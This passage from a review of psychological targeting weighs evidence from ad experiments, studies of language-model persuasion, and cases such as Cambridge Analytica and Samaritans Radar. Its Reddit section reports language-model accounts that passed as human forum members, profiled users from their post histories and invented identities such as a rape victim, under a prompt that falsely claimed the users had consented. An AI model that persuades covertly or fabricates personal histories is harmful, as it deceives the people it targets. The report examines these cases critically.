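| Beauty shop, extraverts | 14.4 | 11.4 |
| Crossword app, low openness | 956 | 415 |
| Crossword app, high openness | 478 | 537 |

In the beauty campaign, the ad for introverts also did fairly well with extraverts. Showing it to everyone would have sold to about 13.6 people per 100,000, compared with 15.1 for matched ads, so matching gains about 11% instead of 54%. That 11% depends on the difference among extraverts between 14.4 buyers per 100,000 for the extravert ad and 11.4 for the introvert ad, which chance could explain. In the crossword campaign, the ad for people low in openness did at least as well as the other ad with both audiences, so showing it to everyone would have worked at least as well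 as matching.

Even so, the researchers inferred each person's profile from a single Like, which they argue makes their estimates conservative. A fuller profile might work better, although they chose Likes from the extremes of each trait, where mistakes are rarer. They also warn that the link between a Like and a trait can change. Liking "Game of Thrones" may have pointed to introversion when the series began in 2011, but less so as the show became more popular.

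### The dispute over the Facebook results

Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018), in *Field studies of psychologically targeted ads face threats to internal validity*, objected that the design could not show what caused the difference in sales. In a proper experiment, chance alone decides who sees which message. But on Facebook, an advertiser chooses an audience, and Facebook's software then decides which members see each ad, based partly on who seems likely to respond.

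Suppose two ads target the same million introverts, and each reaches 100,000 of them. The software may show one ad mostly to women who often shop online and the other mostly to women who rarely do. The first ad would then sell more even if the two were equally persuasive. *New paper on using A-B tests for academic research* (2024), a researcher's summary of later work on the problem, explains that the comparison tools that platforms present as experiments also show the ads to different kinds of users.

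The counts from the crossword campaign are consistent with uneven delivery. Among people low in openness, 18,210 saw the matching ad and 8,926 saw the mismatched one, though unequal budgets could also have produced that gap. In the beauty campaign, the two kinds of ad attracted clicks at the same rate, but 4.6% of people who clicked on a matched ad bought something, compared with 3.0% for a mismatched ad. Matching may have made people more likely to buy, or the two kinds of ad may have drawn different people.

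The original team's *Reply to Eckles et al* agreed that delivery software can threaten field studies of this kind, but argued that it was unlikely to account for their results. The argument seems stronger for the beauty campaign, where each ad did better with its intended audience. The software would have had to find better customers for one ad among introverts and for the other among extraverts to produce that pattern. The argument seems weaker for the crossword app, where one ad produced nearly all of the effect.

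Other critics accepted that there might be an effect but doubted that it was worth much. In a statement from the University of South Australia (2018), Byron Sharp, a marketing professor there, said that location, age, gender and interests already give most brands what they need, and that gains from further tailoring would be "very small indeed". His first point fits the table above, in which most of the gain came from one good ad. He also said that the effects of psychological targeting beyond clicks were poorly defined, but that criticism doesn't fit these campaigns well, since they measured purchases and installs.

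In the beauty campaign, each sale cost about £8 in advertising when the ad was matched and between £10 and £16 when it was mismatched. A retailer would care about that difference even though 99.99% of the people who saw the ads bought nothing.

Personalised advertising in general has better support than psychological targeting. Yeo, Chu and Li (2025) pooled 53 experiments and found that personalised ads were generally more effective than generic ones, although earlier research had found that personalisation can also put people off. But personalisation is a broader category, which includes ads that simply show shoes in the customer's size.

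### Messages written by language models

Language models can tailor a message to far more personality types than a company could with copywriters. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven experiments with 1,788 people that tested whether such messages work. All the profiles came from questionnaires that participants filled in themselves.

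The prompts were short, such as "Write an iPhone ad for someone who is extraverted and enthusiastic". In the first experiment, 120 people compared ads written for opposite ends of a personality trait. People high in extraversion, openness or conscientiousness tended to prefer the ad written for them, but agreeableness made no difference. Later experiments covered sneakers, exercise and climate policy, and had the models tailor messages to people's moral values as well as their personalities. Of 33 effects tested, 30 went in the expected direction and 20 were statistically significant.

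These preferences did not always affect how much people would pay. When people saw several iPhone ads in turn, those who were one standard deviation more extraverted would pay $33 more for the phone in the extraverted ad. When each person saw only one ad, as on a real news feed, they still rated a matched ad as more effective, but matching had no significant effect on what they would pay.

The last experiment came closest to a real campaign. The researchers invited back 297 people whose personality scores they already had, and ChatGPT wrote each of them an ad suited to their most extreme trait. Everyone also rated a generic ad by the same model. For a weekend in Rome, people who saw the personalised ad first rated it 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale than others rated the generic one, and said they would pay $117 more. For Nike sneakers, the differences were not significant. The generic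 ad was a weak comparison because its prompt was simply "Write a short ad for a weekend getaway to Rome", whereas a marketer would have tried several general versions and kept the best.

Effects were smaller for political ads. In *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024) took ten ads that had run on Facebook in Britain and used software to estimate how much each would appeal to people high in openness. Participants rated the ads' persuasiveness from 1 to 5, then completed an openness questionnaire. Ratings fell by 0.07 to 0.08 for every standard deviation by which an ad's openness differed from the reader's. The researchers then had language models rewrite the ads for people high or low in openness. The effect shrank to 0.03 with ChatGPT's versions and was not statistically significant with those of the older GPT-3.

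In the discussion, Simchon and colleagues translate their result into votes. They simulate 100,000 people, count anyone who rates an ad above the middle of the scale as persuaded, and estimate that perfect matching would persuade 2,490 more of them than a typical mismatch would. This definition of persuasion is generous, because someone can find an ad well argued and still vote the other way. The researchers defend their use of ratings by citing a pooled correlation of 0.41 between how persuasive people find a message and their attitudes or intentions. The estimate also assumes that the campaign knows each person's openness, which participants had reported in a questionnaire.

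*LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) compared ads written by a language model with ads written by human experts. In the first experiment, with 400 people who had taken a personality test, the model's ads tailored to openness or neuroticism did as well as the experts' ads, with 51.1% of preferences against 48.9%. In the second, with 800 people, both sides instead wrote ads around general principles of persuasion, such as appeals to authority or to what most people do, and the model's ads won 59.1% of preferences. The experiments used different ads and people, so they can't show directly that general persuasion works better than tailoring, but they do show that a language model's advantage doesn't depend on knowing anything about the reader.

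### Warnings

Most of the evidence so far suggests that telling people a message is tailored doesn't do much to weaken its effect. Such a notice might help if tailored messages work partly because people don't notice the tailoring. In one of the iPhone experiments, the researchers told some participants that an AI had written the ads to appeal to different personalities, and the preference for matched ads stayed about the same.

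*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025) reports three further experiments, with 666, 432 and 669 people. Participants saw political ads that did or did not match their openness, some with a pop-up warning. They rated matched ads as more persuasive, and the warning made no meaningful difference. As in Simchon's work, a questionnaire measured openness. The participants in two of the experiments had taken part in the earlier research. The third used new people and gave the same result.

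Simchon and colleagues cite contrasting earlier research, in which ads lost much of their effect once people learned that the advertiser had used inferred information about them without consent. The two results may be compatible, because the pop-up experiments tested something closer to "this ad matches your personality", which is a milder message than "we worked out your personality from your posts without asking you".

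### Demographic profiles

Other researchers give a language model facts such as a person's age, education and politics. Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either GPT-4 or another person. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) summarises their main result, that GPT-4 with personal information had 81.2% higher odds of persuading its opponent than a human debater without it. If the chance of persuasion starts at 50%, this raises it to 64.4%, the figure usually quoted.

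Comparing GPT-4 with personal information to a human without it changes both who is arguing and what they know. Measuring the effect of the profile requires comparing GPT-4 with and without it. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) lists both versions, each with 300 participants. It pooled seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no overall difference between language models and humans (an effect of 0.02 standard deviations). Only one of its 12 estimates came from a personalised message, so the pooled result provides almost no evidence about profiling.

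Researchers who directly compared personalised messages with generic ones have mostly found little benefit from personalisation. Meguellati and colleagues describe a study by Argyle and colleagues in which messages from GPT-3 changed people's attitudes, but personalised messages did only modestly better than a well-written generic one. They also describe a study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who found GPT-4 about as persuasive as political campaign professionals and saw limited average gains from aligning it with a persona. Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) tested political messages written for individual recipients and found no benefit from the tailoring.

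The largest experiment, published by Hackenburg and colleagues in *Science* in 2025, had 76,977 participants, 19 language models and 707 political issues. It found that persuasiveness depended most on how developers prompted a model and how they trained it after the initial stage. *Sensed but Not Told* (Wei, Qu and colleagues, 2026) likewise interprets the large studies as showing little benefit from microtargeting over a strong generic prompt. In all of these political experiments, participants supplied their own profile details, so none were inferred from posts.

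In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026) used donations to measure the effect of matching charity appeals to their readers. They sorted people into 24 groups by age, gender, politics and religiosity. Each participant read six short posts from cancer charities and could give away any part of a ten-cent bonus. GPT-4.5 had written three of the posts and people had written the other three. In each set of three, one post suited the reader's group, one was general, and one suited a group with the opposite characteristics, so an older, religious, right-leaning man might read an appeal written for a young, non-religious, left-leaning woman.

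In the first experiment, with 658 people, personalised posts did not raise significantly more than general ones, and wrongly personalised posts raised less than correctly personalised ones. In the second, with 642 people, a personalised post received 13.7% of the bonus on average, a general post 11.1% and a wrongly personalised post 11.0%. The second experiment had new human writers, who wrote for people like themselves and could win a prize for the best appeals. That may explain part of the difference in results, although the language model's posts were the same in both experiments.

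A wrong profile more clearly harmed how people judged the model's posts. In the second experiment, readers rated the model's correctly personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, about the same as its general posts (4.94), but rated its wrongly personalised posts about 0.4 points lower, at 4.55. Human-written posts showed no such drop, perhaps because the model tailored its posts more heavily to the group it was told to address.

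### Putting the two conditions together

Suppose a campaign has two versions of a message, one for extraverts and one for introverts. Among people of either type, the matching version persuades 4 more in 100 than the other. The campaign has no questionnaire data, so it estimates everyone's extraversion from their posts and sends the extravert version to the half of its list with the higher estimates.

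How many people get the right version depends on the correlation, r, between the estimates and the true scores. If both follow bell curves in the usual joint way, then:

share correctly matched = 1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

The formula comes from geometry. Two scores with correlation r behave like a random point's positions along two lines that cross at an angle whose cosine is r. The scores fall on opposite sides of their medians only if the point lies in one of two wedges, each as wide as that angle. When r is 0, the lines are at right angles and the wedges cover half of all directions, so matching is no better than chance. As r approaches 1, the wedges narrow to nothing.

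Sending the two versions at random would match half the people, so the gain from using the profile is 4 points multiplied by the extra share it matches correctly. At r = 0.2, the extra share is 0.064, and the gain is about 0.26 points.

The table also includes a tougher comparison, in which everyone gets the same good general message. The assumption is that this message persuades 1 fewer person in 100 than the right version would, and 3 more than the wrong version would.

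| Correlation between estimated and true trait | People who get the right version | Gain over random sending (points) | Gain or loss against a good general message (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 56% | 0.26 | −0.74 |
| 0.3 | 60% | 0.39 | −0.61 |
| 0.4 | 63% | 0.52 | −0.48 |
| 0.6 | 70% | 0.82 | −0.18 |
| 1 (perfect knowledge) | 100% | 2.00 | +1.00 |

At the accuracy researchers usually get from posts, the campaign gains between an eighth and a quarter of the advantage over random sending that perfect knowledge would give it. It does worse than it would by sending everyone the good general message. To break even with that message, it would have to match 75% of people correctly, which requires a correlation of about 0.71 between predicted and actual trait scores. The highest correlation for a personality trait predicted from Likes in Kosinski and colleagues' study was 0.43.

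Whether imperfect matching helps depends heavily on how well the general message works. If its effect is exactly halfway between those of the correctly and wrongly matched versions, any accuracy above chance helps. In the charity experiment, a sender who matched 56% of people correctly would have lost about 0.18 points in readers' ratings of the model's posts compared with sending everyone the general post. The same sender would have gained about 1.4% of the bonus in donations, because wrongly personalised posts raised almost as much as general ones. Real errors would probably be milder than those in the experiment, where the wrong profile got several characteristics wrong at once.

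A careful sender could limit the extravert version to the tenth of people with the highest estimates and give everyone in the middle the general message. At r = 0.4, about 77% of that top tenth are on the extraverted side, compared with 63% when the campaign splits the whole list in two. That is enough to beat the good general message, but only by about 0.1 points and only among the people targeted. At r = 0.2 the share is 64%, which is too low to beat it.

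Some characteristics are much easier to infer than extraversion. The age-guessing software described earlier, with its correlation of 0.86, would put 83% of people on the correct side of the median, so a campaign could tailor to age more accurately than to extraversion. The experiments on partisan forums showed that political allegiance is also easier to infer from posts. Age and politics are weaker on the second condition, because tailoring to demographics has added little in most of the political experiments.

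The calculation assumes that the whole benefit comes from one trait, though a model could combine dozens of clues about a person. Matz and colleagues had planned to give ChatGPT each person's full personality profile, but dropped the idea when it wrote separate sentences for openness, extraversion and conscientiousness instead of a single appeal. They were using GPT-3.5, and current models would probably do better. Better writing raises the 4 points in the example but doesn't correct errors in the profile. When the profile is wrong, more skilful tailoring may do more damage to the sender's case, as the charity posts suggest.

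### When small gains matter

A quarter of a percentage point is a negligible change in one person's chance of being persuaded, but a campaign that reaches 10 million people would persuade about 26,000 more of them than if it sent its messages at random. Simchon and colleagues make this argument about elections, which are often decided by fractions of a percentage point. It holds only if the other side does nothing similar, the effect lasts until polling day, and the people who change their minds live where the vote is close. The rating experiments tested none of these conditions, since participants rated each message right after reading it. Reaching more people also increases the effect of a good general message just as much, without requiring profiles.

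That last point is weaker when messages cost little to produce. When a human had to write every version, a gain of a quarter of a point would rarely have justified the work, but the 2024 ChatGPT experiments used one-sentence prompts. Once a sender has the profiles, sending ten versions costs hardly more than sending one, so even an unreliable advantage may be worth pursuing. Simchon and colleagues also note that asking ChatGPT to rephrase a political ad for a personality type did not break OpenAI's usage rules at the time, so the software did not block it.

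A small average effect can hide large effects on a few people. If a message does nothing to 99 people in 100 and makes the other one 25 percentage points more likely to act, the average effect is a quarter of a point. That hardly matters for a shampoo ad, but Matz and colleagues raise the case of an online casino that targets people whose traits are associated with pathological gambling. Most of them would ignore the ad, and the few who could not would be harmed. Judged only by the average response, the campaign would look nearly ineffective, and researchers would need a very large sample to identify the people it harmed.

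The same reasoning supports benevolent uses. Matz and colleagues suggest sending advice or self-help material to highly neurotic people who show early signs of depression. A health service could accept a small average effect if a few people sought treatment who would otherwise have gone without. Wrong guesses would do little harm, because people who aren't depressed can ignore a link to a helpline. A casino also loses little money on wrong guesses, and the harm comes from targeting the people it has identified correctly.

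### Messages timed to a mood

Almost all of these experiments concern traits, which change slowly. Participants fill in a questionnaire, sometimes months before the test, and see the message regardless of how they feel at the time. Such experiments can't show what happens when a sender waits until someone feels bad. Posts may be better suited to detecting bad moods than to profiling character, since the profiles that Harry and colleagues inferred varied more between one person's posts than between people, and some of that variation was probably due to mood.

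Software needs hundreds of posts by Dana, the invented warehouse worker, to guess how extraverted she is, and it will often be wrong. But it can tell she is having a bad night from a single post, written at four in the morning, saying that she can't face another shift and doesn't know how she will pay the rent. A lender could show her a general ad for a quick loan within the minute, without knowing anything about her personality.

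Simchon and colleagues mention reports that Facebook had technology that could identify when teenagers felt "worthless" and "insecure". Facebook said that advertisers never had access to the technology and that its use was experimental.

A small experiment by Wei and colleagues comes closest to testing timing, though it used bodily signals rather than posts. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and argued with a chatbot about four of their own opinions while the headset's sensors recorded their heart rate and pupil size. In half of the conversations, the chatbot received these readings and was instructed to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. During the first two conversations, participants didn't know the chatbot could do this.

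In the first two of the four conversations, people rated the chatbot's persuasiveness 3.75 out of 7 when it had the readings and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four, they moved towards its position in 53% of the conversations with readings and 26% of those without. After the researchers told participants about the sensing, the gap in ratings shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33. The disclosure may have caused this, but it always came halfway through, so fatigue or practice could also explain the change.

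The experiment can't show that the chatbot read anyone's feelings correctly. The adaptive chatbot had both the readings and extra instructions to think about the person's state and choose a tone, while the other version had neither, so part of the difference between them could come from the instructions alone. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions and made more statements, which may have made it sound more confident. With 24 participants aged 18 to 40, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

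The most important experiment would be hard for researchers to run. It would wait for people to post something desperate, then send a random selection of them a message designed to exploit it. Wei and colleagues had approval to conceal the sensing for two conversations about everyday opinions, which didn't put participants' health, money or safety at stake. An ethics board would be unlikely to approve the same design with real loans or gambling, but a company that runs ads through its own delivery software wouldn't need an ethics board's approval.

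## Recorded uses by platforms, researchers, charities and governments

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the news feeds of 689,003 people to test whether hiding positive or negative posts would change what they wrote themselves. No university ethics board reviewed this experiment on users' emotions. Adam Kramer, a data scientist at the company, published the results in 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the study at Cornell University.

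### Facebook's experiment on moods

Software classified posts crudely, counting a post as positive if it contained at least one word from a list of positive words and as negative if it contained one from a second list. "I'm not happy" would probably count as positive. The researchers never saw the text of the posts. For one group of users, the software gave each positive post by a friend a 10% to 90% chance of being hidden, and the chance varied by user. It did the same with negative posts for a second group, and hid a similar number of posts at random for comparison groups.

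When people saw fewer positive posts, the share of positive words in their own updates fell by 0.1 percentage points and the share of negative words rose by 0.04 points. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect, of about the same size. The average participant wrote about 200 words that week, so hiding positive posts led to roughly one fewer positive word for every five people. These differences are unlikely to be due to chance in samples this large, but the words people post are weak evidence of how they feel. For example, someone whose friends all seem miserable might tone down a cheerful post out of tact.

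None of the participants knew about the experiment. Kramer and colleagues argued that users had given informed consent by accepting Facebook's data policy when they opened their accounts. Cornell's ethics board had decided that the project fell outside its remit because Facebook had run it for internal purposes. The journal's editor, Verma, accepted in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that US rules on research with people did not bind a private company, but he was concerned that Facebook may not have fully respected the principles of informed consent and allowing people to opt out. The journal did not withdraw the paper. Facebook defended the experiment and later admitted that it had conducted it in the wrong way, according to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*. Since the researchers measured only words, they could not tell whether the week-long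 experiment harmed anyone who was already unwell.

### The leaked document on teenagers

Simchon and colleagues mention reports that Facebook identified insecure teenagers. These go back to a story in the newspaper *The Australian* on 1 May 2017. According to a summary of the story for the German broadcaster DW, *Leaked document shows Facebook targeting 'insecure' youth* (Cabulea, 2017), a leaked document described an analysis of data from more than six million young people, intended to determine when they felt insecure. The document suggested that Facebook meant to sell the results to advertising partners.

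Facebook replied the same week in *Comments on Research and Ad Targeting*, calling the premise of the story misleading and saying it had no tools for targeting people by emotional state. It said an Australian researcher had done the analysis, using anonymous, aggregated data, to help marketers understand how people express themselves, and that nobody had used it to target ads. Facebook also admitted that the work had not gone through its research review process.

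Both accounts say that Facebook analysed young people's emotional expression and shared the work with an advertiser, but they differ on its purpose. Facebook's answer also does not rule out a use that requires no individual profiles. For example, if group data showed that teenagers felt worst on Sunday evenings, an advertiser could buy ordinary ads for that time.

Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, told a US Senate subcommittee in April 2025 that the company could identify when users aged 13 to 17 felt worthless or helpless, and that it shared this information with advertisers. Meta, Facebook's parent company, rejected her testimony as false. Her account contradicts the 2017 statement and comes from someone who worked there at the time, but it doesn't document an ad campaign, so the claim that any teenager saw an ad because software judged them to be unhappy remains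 an allegation.

### Cambridge Analytica

More investigators have examined Cambridge Analytica than any other case here. It was the brand name of a group of political consultancies that included the British company SCL Elections. In 2017, the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, began investigating the political use of personal data. It reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and reported its conclusions in a letter to Parliament (ICO, 2020).

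The data came from an app called "thisisyourdigitallife", built by Aleksandr Kogan, an academic at Cambridge University. About 300,000 Facebook users took its personality quiz and let the app read their data, which also gave it access to the data of any friends whose privacy settings allowed it. Facebook estimated that the app reached the data of up to 87 million people. The friends did not know that anyone was profiling them.

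Facebook tightened its rules for apps in April 2014 and refused Kogan's request for an exemption, but it gave existing apps a grace period. His company kept collecting data during that time and agreed in June 2014 to sell the results to SCL.

Kogan used the quiz-takers' data to learn which Likes went with which personality scores, much as Kosinski and colleagues had done, and then predicted their friends' traits. SCL matched his data to its own files by name, date of birth and location. The combined records covered about 30 million American voters and included their addresses, their likely party, how often they voted and their predicted personality. Other models scored people on their likely response to pages such as "the Bible", "gay rights" and "National Rifle Association", so that campaigns could target advertising at clusters of similar voters.

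The regulator found little new in the methods. SCL mostly used free, widely available software and tried standard models until one predicted well. The models had some success with people whose data had gone into building them, but the regulator thought their accuracy on anyone else "was likely much lower". This is an expert judgement based on the company's materials, because the investigators had no independent personality scores to test the predictions against. At most 300,000 of the 30 million voters can have taken the quiz, so at least 99% of the personality profiles were guesses about people outside the training data.

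Internal messages show that some of the company's own staff also worried that its leadership was claiming more in public than the data could support. SCL claimed in its marketing material to have over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the regulator thought might be an exaggeration. A 2015 list of its holdings included up to 3,000 pieces of consumer data per person, 570 Facebook Likes and just ten items of psychological data, each covering only part of the population.

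The investigators could not establish whether the profiles influenced a vote. They suspected that campaigns had used some of the data in the 2016 US presidential election, but could not determine from the digital evidence whether any specific part of it had gone into a particular campaign. They also found that the data could not have been used in Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, because the data Kogan passed on concerned American voters. Two years earlier, Elizabeth Denham, the commissioner, had written that "We may never know" whether campaigns had influenced people without their knowledge. *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018), from the Society for Computers and Law, quotes the passage.

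Cambridge Analytica closed, and the regulator fined SCL Elections £18,000 for ignoring an enforcement notice. Facebook paid £500,000. Alexander Nix, a director of SCL Elections, was barred from serving as a company director for seven years. In 2017 he certified to Facebook that the company had deleted all of Kogan's data, but the investigators found that its staff were unsure how well the deletion had worked.

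A former member of the parliamentary sub-committee that had questioned Denham argued in Byline Times (2020) that the letter was too narrow. For instance, it left out a recent Channel 4 News report that the Trump campaign had tried to deter African-Americans from voting. This objection is about how campaigns used voter data in general, so it doesn't weaken the regulator's finding about the personality models, which was based on the company's own files.

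### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

The Reddit experiment is unusual because its profiles came from people's posts and the researchers measured the effect. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich had language models argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum of almost four million members. Users post an opinion, invite others to challenge it, and award a public "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their mind.

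The draft paper *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes the method. For posts chosen to receive a personalised reply, one model read the user's last 100 posts and comments and inferred gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation. Other models used this profile to write 16 candidate replies. A further model compared the candidates in pairs until one was left, and an account posing as an ordinary member posted it, usually about 15 minutes after the original post. A researcher checked each comment for harmful content. 404 Media printed the profiling prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The prompt instructed the model to look for clues such as regional slang, local sports teams and mentions of college, and falsely stated that the users had given informed consent.

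The researchers replied to 1,061 posts but excluded those that their authors later deleted, leaving a sample of 478. Each post was randomly assigned to one of three versions of the software.

| Who wrote the reply | Information used | Replies that earned a delta | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, personalised | The post and the inferred profile | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Model, generic | The post alone | 16.8% | 12–23% |
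| Model, community style | The post, after training on earlier successful comments | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | Whatever they chose to read | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The profile added 1.2 percentage points. With around 160 posts in each group, the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere between a loss of 7 points and a gain of 9 or 10, so the result is compatible with no gain, a substantial gain, or the small gains in the earlier persuasion experiments. The researchers reported no check of whether the inferred ages, ethnicities and politics were right, so a small gain could mean either that tailoring does little or that many of the profiles were wrong. They also excluded more than half of the posts, which would distort the comparison if one kind of reply made people more likely to delete their post.

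The gap between the models and ordinary users is much larger, but the comparison favours the models. Each model's reply was selected as the best of 16 drafts, while the human figure includes every direct reply to a post, however hasty. The accounts also invented personal histories. According to the forum's moderators, CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*, one claimed to be a victim of rape, another a trauma counsellor and a third a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Honest commenters cannot choose a life story to suit the argument. A delta also shows only that someone publicly conceded a point on a forum where people had asked for counterarguments.

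Nobody on the forum knew about the experiment while it was running. The forum's rules prohibit undisclosed AI comments, and the moderators said they would have refused permission if asked. The researchers told them only afterwards, explaining that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that its importance justified breaking the rules. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, said the company had not known either. A spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that Reddit had spotted most of the accounts before the disclosure, presumably without knowing they were part of an experiment. By the end, the accounts had posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder, and the researchers noted that no forum member had raised the suspicion that AI had written them.

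#### The ethics committee's part

A year earlier, in April 2024, the researchers had sent the university's ethics committee a plan for a project on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political debate. One of its four studies would put chatbots into online forums, a university spokeswoman confirmed to the *Washington Post* (Ho, 2025). The committee called that study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, tell participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. They ignored the last point and told participants nothing until the experiment was over. The university says the committee's recommendations are not legally binding, although the researchers' draft cites the committee's approval.

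The committee also never assessed the profiling. The moderators wrote that the researchers had planned arguments based on values, and switched to personalised ones during the experiment without going back to the committee. The researchers had pointed to a rule that lets them apply for several studies together before the details of each are fixed. The committee reviewed four studies at once, and one was still vague.

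The university's position changed as criticism grew. Its committee first told the moderators that a careful investigation had taken place and that the lead researcher had received a formal warning. The committee considered the risks minimal and thought that suppressing the paper would be disproportionate to the value of its insights. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) described the university as standing by its approval. After Lee announced "formal legal demands", the university said that the researchers had decided of their own accord not to publish. It promised that the committee would review studies more strictly and consult online communities before experiments begin.

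The university later told Swissinfo that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the study only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible and nobody from the university had been involved at the time. This is hard to reconcile with the study's draft, which cites the university's approval, and with the formal warning to the lead researcher. Zurich's data protection commissioner said she was concerned about the apparent profiling of users but did not yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals.

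The researchers apologised to the forum's members and stopped using the data. Nobody assessed whether the comments had harmed particular people. The moderators' complaint was mostly about the community, whose members expect to be talking to one another. They also pointed out that OpenAI had recently studied AI persuasion using a downloaded copy of the forum, without experimenting on its members. That design deceives no one, but it can't show how people respond when they don't know they are being studied, which is why the researchers went ahead with their experiment.

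### Samaritans Radar

Charities and platforms have used similar inferences to find people in danger. Samaritans, the British suicide prevention charity, launched a free Twitter tool called Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to have Radar search the public tweets of the accounts they followed for words and phrases that suggested distress. BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* lists "hate myself", "tired of being alone", "depressed" and "help me" among them. When Radar found a match, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet and guidance on offering support. A Cardiff University team helped derive the word list from Twitter data with machine learning, according to Cardiff University's *Collaborative Online Social Media Observatory contributes to potentially life-saving mobile app* (2014).

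The person being watched received no notice. If Dana, the invented warehouse worker, had tweeted that she was depressed about her team losing again, a suicide prevention charity could have sent an email about her to any follower who had signed up. According to the petition *Shut down Samaritans Radar*, the software was analysing more than 900,000 accounts one day after the launch. The petition's supporters did not explain how they arrived at the figure, but a few thousand subscribers who each followed a few hundred accounts would be enough to reach it.

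Many of the objections came from people with mental health problems who used Twitter. They feared that an abuser could sign up and learn when a target was at their lowest. They also expected people to censor their own tweets, which would damage a place where they found support. Samaritans suspended the tool on 7 November, nine days after the launch, and apologised. It closed the tool permanently in March 2015 and deleted all the data.

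The Information Commissioner's Office examined the tool and wrote to the charity that December. Information Rights and Wrongs' blog post *ICO* (2015) reproduces the letter. Samaritans had argued that it wasn't responsible for the data under the law and that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. The regulator disagreed on both points. The charity had designed and promoted the tool, which stored flagged tweets and counted the flags against each account. A tweet also means something different in an email from Samaritans saying that the writer may be going through a tough time. The regulator concluded that the tool had risked causing distress and was unlikely to have complied with data protection law.

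The letter also mentions press figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine, or 24 false alarms for every real one. The regulator did not check that figure, but it is consistent with low base rates. The charity had tested the tool on a large number of people, but most were connected with the project and many were keen for it to succeed.

The evidence Samaritans cited for Radar also didn't support sending alerts about individuals. It was a 2013 study that found an association between rates of tweets from people judged to be at risk and actual suicide rates. Such an association can help a health department compare populations, but it doesn't show that any one person who tweets a phrase from Radar's list is in danger.

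The regulator knew of no complaint showing that anyone had suffered damage or distress while the tool was running, so the harm people feared was largely unconfirmed. There was no sign of benefit either, because nine days was too short to show whether an email had led anyone to help a friend.

### Facebook's search for suicide risk

Facebook announced a more ambitious system three years later. *Getting Our Community Help in Real Time* (Rosen, 2017) described software that looks for patterns in posts and live videos that may express suicidal thoughts. Unlike Radar, it alerts a trained employee, who reads the post and decides what to do. Facebook usually shows the user a helpline number and a prompt to contact a friend. If the danger looks immediate, it may contact the local authorities, who can send someone to check on the person.

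Facebook's engineers wrote in a description of the system that the strongest signals of risk are reports from friends or family and the comments under the post. The software therefore relies partly on other people's concern, which probably makes it better than software that reads only the person's own words. However, it works less well for people who have few friends on the site. The engineers acknowledged that it missed some posts that expressed real suicidal thoughts.

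Facebook has published how often it acts. In the month before the launch, first responders checked on people more than 100 times after the software detected a risk, according to Fortune (2017). Facebook (2018) reported that the total was over 1,000 by September 2018. Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress* (2026) reports more than 19,000 referrals to emergency services worldwide in 2025, or about 52 a day.

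These figures don't form a trend, because the first two count checks that began with automatic detection, while the 2025 figure covers any post that Meta became aware of and judged a credible risk, so it may include posts that friends reported. More importantly, the figures count referrals rather than outcomes. Meta's *Suicide prevention* says that such checks have saved lives, and some probably have. But the counts don't show how many people were in danger when help arrived, how many had been joking or quoting a song, or how many visits made things worse.

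The human reviewer should remove many false alarms before anyone visits the user's home, but they see only the post and the content around it, and they have to decide quickly.

Facebook left the European Union out of the 2017 launch. Press reports at the time attributed this to the EU's data protection law, which restricts profiling people on sensitive matters such as health. Europeans who posted suicidal thoughts had to rely on friends to report them, which is a disadvantage if the software saves lives. The philosopher Halsband (2022) weighs privacy and autonomy against the duty to help, and argues that cooperation between public and private institutions could contribute importantly to preventing suicide. Public involvement might also make it easier to find out what happened after each alert, since hospitals and emergency services hold records that Meta lacks.

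Meta is extending suicide-risk detection from public posts to private conversations. In July 2026 it said it was building a way to contact emergency services when an adult's or teenager's conversation with its chatbot, Meta AI, suggests an imminent risk of suicide. It also alerts parents who supervise a teenager's Instagram account if the teenager repeatedly searches for terms related to suicide or self-harm within a short time. A chatbot conversation is likely to contain more direct evidence than a post, because the chatbot can ask what the person means. But people may tell a chatbot things they would never post, and some may stop if they learn that it can contact emergency services.

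### Purchases and plans by governments

Public authorities receive inferences about individuals through Facebook's alerts, but some agencies have bought software to make their own. Documents that journalists obtained in 2023 showed that US Customs and Border Protection had bought tools from Fivecast, an Australian company that advertised its product as able to detect sentiment and emotion in online posts. Researchers have found that the accuracy of such inferences falls between platforms and groups, which would probably be a serious problem for a border agency because it deals with people from many countries who write in many languages. The purchase alone doesn't show that officers used the emotion scores or that a score counted against a traveller.

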